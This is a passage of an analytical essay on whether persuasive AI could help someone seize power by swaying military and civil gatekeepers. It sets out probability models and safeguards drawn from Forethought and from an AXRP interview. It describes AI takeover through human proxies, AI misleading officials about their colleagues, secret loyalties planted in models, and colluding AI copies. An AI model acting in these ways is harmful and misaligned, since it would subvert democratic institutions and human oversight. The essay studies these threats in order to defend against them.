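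*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* goes further, arguing that an AI only a little more persuasive than people could take over a country through human proxies, since dictators such as Lenin rose to power with only human abilities. The AI could back many candidates and drop those who made no progress. The heads of AI companies would be its first and most obvious targets. The essay also reports a friend's opposing view that there is something close to an efficient market for power, in which people notice when someone gains influence in a strange new way, and they adapt and push back.

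The historical examples are weaker evidence than they look, because they include only people who succeeded. The essay acknowledges that most people with such ambitions fail, and answers that the AI could back many candidates. But then the AI's success would depend more on waiting for a crisis and choosing well than on persuading any particular minister. One reader suggests in a comment that AI will become superhuman at mathematics long before persuasion, because people evolved to be good at persuading one another. The later experiments in which AI beat champion debaters count against this, at least for short written arguments about policy. Another reader expects that if everyone had persuasive AI, more people would compete for power and power would end up more evenly spread.

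Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* is more sceptical, and cites the finding that personal targeting adds little. But it is about mass publics, and an election with millions of voters differs from a crisis in which only ten people matter. None of these writers estimates how many of the people who matter in such a crisis would be undecided.

### Ten gatekeepers

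Suppose that a seizure of power succeeds if at least seven of ten gatekeepers acquiesce. If each independently has a 50% chance of acquiescing, the attempt succeeds about 17% of the time (in 176 of the 1,024 equally likely combinations of choices). If AI persuasion raises each person's chance to 60%, the attempt succeeds about 38% of the time, so a modest change in each person more than doubles the plotter's chances.

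Now suppose that five of the ten are certain to acquiesce and the other five are certain to refuse. The average chance is still 50%, but the plotter always gets five people and so always fails. The table also includes a case in between. Each undecided person has a 50% chance of acquiescing before persuasion and a 60% chance after it.

| The ten gatekeepers | Success before persuasion | Success after persuasion |
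|---|---|---|
| All ten undecided | 17% | 38% |
| Three certain to acquiesce, three certain to refuse, four undecided | 6% | 13% |
| Five certain to acquiesce, five certain to refuse | 0% | 0% |

People who agree about how persuasive AI is could therefore still disagree about whether it would help a plotter, because they disagree about how many gatekeepers have already made up their minds. The rise from 50% to 60% is an assumption, since the experiments measured movement on an opinion scale and nobody knows how to convert that into a general's chance of obeying.

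Replacing people would work in every row. If all ten are undecided and the plotter replaces three of them with obedient machines, he needs only four of the remaining seven, and his chance rises to 50%. To do as well by persuasion, he would have to raise each of the ten people's chance of cooperating from 50% to about 65%. If five are certain to refuse, replacing any two of them guarantees success. These figures assume that the others don't react to the replacements, but in practice the replacements might alarm them.

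Gatekeepers also watch one another, so their choices are rarely independent. Suppose one of the ten has to act first and in public. If he acquiesces, each of the other nine has a 70% chance of acquiescing too, and if he refuses, each has a 30% chance. Everyone's overall chance is still 50%, but the attempt now succeeds 37% of the time, because people tend to end up on the same side. If the plotter influences only the first man, raising his chance of acquiescing from 50% to 60%, the attempt's chance of success rises by about 7 points, to 44%. The same influence would add less than 2 points if the others could not see his choice.

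The first man's visible refusal can also cancel the effect of persuading the others. If he refuses, and an AI then privately raises the chance that each of the other nine goes along from 30% to 40%, the attempt still succeeds less than 3% of the time. Some gatekeepers might also react in the opposite way, staying passive while they think somebody else will object and becoming alarmed when the first man goes along. If the others are each 30% likely to go along after he does and 70% likely after he refuses, persuading him lowers the plotter's chances from 24% to 20%. A plotter would therefore need to know how the others would react, as well as whom to approach.

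### If interests decide

When most gatekeepers have already made up their minds because of their posts, their patrons and the penalties they would likely face, a better argument about the emergency or the law will add little. AI could still help a plotter find the few who are undecided. It could also mislead people about their own interests, but people who have spent years working out what those interests are would be hard to mislead.

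The most useful warning signs would probably appear long before a crisis, such as a leader replacing independent officials with dependants, or gaining control over who can dismiss, pay or prosecute officials. Giving an AI system the work of an official who could have refused orders is the same kind of change, even if the leader presents it as a way to save money.

The safeguards that fit this case change what people can gain or lose, or limit what one person can command. Officials with secure posts can refuse more safely, and the prospect of punishment after a failed seizure gives them a selfish reason to do so. For automated forces, Forethought recommends that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers or require several approvals. It also recommends buying military systems from more than one supplier and barring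 government AI from serving partisan interests. Teaching officials to recognise manipulation would help little here, since they would already understand what they were acquiescing to.

### If expectations about others decide

If a gatekeeper mainly wants to avoid standing alone, an AI would have to mislead him about what his colleagues are doing, and mislead them about him in the same way. It would not have to change his opinion of the president or the constitution. A modest amount of persuasion could have its largest effect in this case, but the truth could also undo that effect fastest, since one commander's public refusal may be enough to show the others that they were misled.

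Dependence on a single source would be a warning sign even in normal times. If all ten gatekeepers did whatever one adviser recommended, they would all acquiesce or all refuse, and anyone who controlled the adviser would control the result. During a crisis, the warning sign would be reports that suddenly agree but that nobody can trace to separate sources, particularly if commanders can no longer reach one another through their usual channels.

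Officers therefore need ways to check on their colleagues without going through the same system. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggested having two separately developed AI systems check each other for hidden loyalties, or letting one shut down a robot that the other controls. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* advises against large shared memories that would help copies of one AI coordinate across a government. It is less confident that rival AIs would expose each other's lies, since they might collude, or neither might be able to see what the other had told an official. Two honest systems could also repeat the same false report if both relied on the same source.

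Reliable communication could also help a coup, because disloyal officers could use it to discover that most of their colleagues support the coup, just as loyal officers could use it to discover that most oppose it. It is therefore a better safeguard in an army whose officers mostly want to obey the law, as Davidson believes American officers do.

### If private convictions decide

Some gatekeepers will do what they think is lawful or right whatever their colleagues do. A plotter would have to persuade them individually, which is the situation most like the published experiments. An AI could patiently answer each person's objections when few human lawyers are available. It might have most success with people who already partly believe there is an emergency. It might also persuade a doubtful officer that someone else is responsible for judging whether an order is lawful, so that he obeys without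 deciding that it is.

Forethought raises a similar worry that military leaders could use AI to write justifications careful enough to persuade other AI systems to support their coup. If such justifications could persuade a system trained to follow the law, they might also persuade a human lawyer.

The warning signs are harder to see because the persuasion happens in private. One sign would be several offices adopting the same unfamiliar legal theory within a few days. Another would be a ministry excluding its independent lawyers from decisions they used to review. Neither is proof by itself, since officials also repeat one another's arguments for innocent reasons.

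Governments can reduce the danger by deciding in advance which orders are unlawful and giving officers human legal advisers whom the person issuing the order cannot dismiss. Forethought also wants developers to publish the rules for how their models should behave. Those rules should require models to be truthful and forbid them to influence users covertly. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* proposes that outside researchers test models for honesty and publicise the lies they find. But it argues that training a model to seek the truth probably would not help if earlier training had already failed to stop it deceiving people. Even a truthful model could mislead an official by showing him only the evidence for one side, and tests of individual statements would not catch this.

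All three cases may occur in the same crisis. One general may fear prison, another may be waiting to see what the first does, and a third may think that a soldier must always obey. A government that guards against only one of these cases would leave the plotter free to focus on people in the other two.

### Defenders, and the new gatekeepers

People who oppose a seizure of power can also use AI to persuade gatekeepers. If they lower each of ten undecided people from 50% to 40%, the plotter's chance falls from 17% to about 5%. If both sides are equally effective and their efforts cancel out, it stays at 17%. Unequal access to AI is therefore a large part of the danger. Forethought recommends sharing the best strategic AI widely, or at least with legislators from every party, auditors and many of the developer's employees. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar favoured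 giving several branches of government access to the best systems and building AI tools that help people make sense of events.

Even with equal tools, the two sides would not have equal access to the gatekeepers. A commander can order a colonel to attend a briefing, whereas an opposition legislator may not have the colonel's phone number. Defenders have one advantage in that they can often tell the truth. A colonel who checks a report will become more confident in it if it is true, and may turn against whoever sent it if it is false. But both sides may claim to be defending the constitution, and Forethought acknowledges that it isn't obvious what an AI should do when different authorities disagree about what is legal.

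AI may also change who the gatekeepers are. As armies and ministries automate, a ruler would depend less on colonels and more on the people who buy, train, test and secure the machines. Davidson told AXRP that someone who wanted to give a company's AI a secret loyalty would ideally have help from both the team that shapes its values and the team that tests it. These people could refuse months or years before a crisis. However, unlike many officers, they have not spent their careers in an institution that teaches them to stay out of politics, and we know even less about what would lead them to refuse.

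Automation may also leave fewer gatekeepers. If only three remained and a plotter needed two, he would succeed half the time without persuading anyone, and 65% of the time if he raised each gatekeeper's chance of cooperating from 50% to 60%. Forethought wants companies and governments to keep more people involved than the work requires, for instance by having separate human teams control different stages of AI development even after AI could do all of it.

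AI systems could take over some of the refusing from people if developers train them to obey the law and reject orders that would help a coup. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, objected that the law is often unclear and that breaking it has sometimes led to good results, as when the United States broke away from Britain. Davidson accepted that even careful rules might lock in too much. He added that a state that automates its army also determines, intentionally or not, whom that army will support in a constitutional crisis.
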